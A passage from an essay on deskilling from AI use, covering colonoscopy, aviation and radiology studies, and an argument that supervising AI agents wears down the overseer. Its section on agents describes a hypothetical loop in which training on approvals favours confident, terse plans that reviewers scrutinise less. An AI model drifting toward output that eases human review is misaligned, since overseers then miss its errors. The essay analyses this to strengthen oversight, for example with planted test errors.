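The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. The inexperienced Norwegians also had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

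A Japanese study of 4,712 patients, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation because only half of the endoscopy rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not decline over three years. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study was observational, so this possibility needs to be tested in a proper trial, but it shows how a hospital's detection rate could rise while its search for cancer gets worse.

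Even if the Polish drop is real, AI could still be worth using. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI. Suppose a hospital gains 4 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off. Its overall detection rate then falls only if the AI is off for more than 40% of patients. This rough calculation combines figures from different countries and treats all adenomas as equally important.

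### Practising without the machine

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. They also call their own colonoscopy study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may use the time for something more useful, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

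Practice is easier to arrange in some jobs than in others. Pilots can fly by hand in a simulator, where a mistake injures nobody. Radiologists can read archived scans without the software and compare their answers with what surgeons found. But an endoscopist who turns off helpful software to practice on a real patient could miss an adenoma. The endoscopist could search each part of the bowel unaided and then look again with the AI on, but that would take longer.

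Practice also has to match the skill the reviewer needs. A pilot who often lands by hand hasn't necessarily learned to diagnose a faulty sensor while several alarms are sounding. A radiologist should therefore practise finding errors in drafts as well as reading scans alone. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice is enough, so a hospital would have to test its doctors regularly without AI and adjust the amount of practice based on the results.

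*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems deliberately assign people some tasks that would otherwise go to AI, accepting a small loss of efficiency to maintain their skills. This matters most for beginners. If the software handles all the easy scans and passes only the hard ones to people, a new radiologist has no easy scans to learn from. The paper suggests that AI could at first help junior staff with templates, then withdraw that help as they improve.

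### When overseeing AI agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is worse with AI agents, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent get out of practice, like the operators Bainbridge described. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval, so users tire and start approving without paying much attention.

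Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop to Bainbridge's older argument. Developers can train the agent on people's approvals. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of plans that list their assumptions and 95% of short, confidently worded plans, although both kinds contain equally many errors. Without any developer intending it, training on these approvals would favour the short plans, which give reviewers less to check, so reviewers would miss more errors and approve even more plans.

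Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the full loop as a possibility, not an observation. Its evidence for declining skills includes self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI. Neither measures how many of an agent's errors people catch after six months of supervising it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. The newer colonoscopy studies offer some support for the objection, since they found no clear lasting loss of skill. But a programmer who supervises an agent could lose more skill than an endoscopist who uses AI, because the endoscopist still holds the camera and searches the bowel, while the programmer may stop writing code altogether.

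Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. Tired reviewers then don't have to notice their own tiredness. A developer could also exclude approvals from training data if they came from sessions in which the reviewer missed planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that developers should check approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before training on them.

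### Who checks after launch

Somebody has to keep running all these tests after the software goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is stronger than the evidence supports. A hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a paper, and 12 studies is a small sample. Yesil also doesn't name the review, which makes its methods hard to check. The finding still fits the British checklist study, which looked back at two AI deployments. When those systems went live, monitoring plans and rules for stopping the software were among the less complete preparations,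 while data protection and purchasing were more complete.

Hospitals understandably sign the contract first and leave the monitoring plan for later, because they can't buy software without a contract but can easily switch it on without a plan. A hospital could also require the plan before launch. In it, the hospital would have to name the people who plant the errors and reread the sampled scans, give them paid time for this work, and set the catch rate below which it would change the review or stop using the software.
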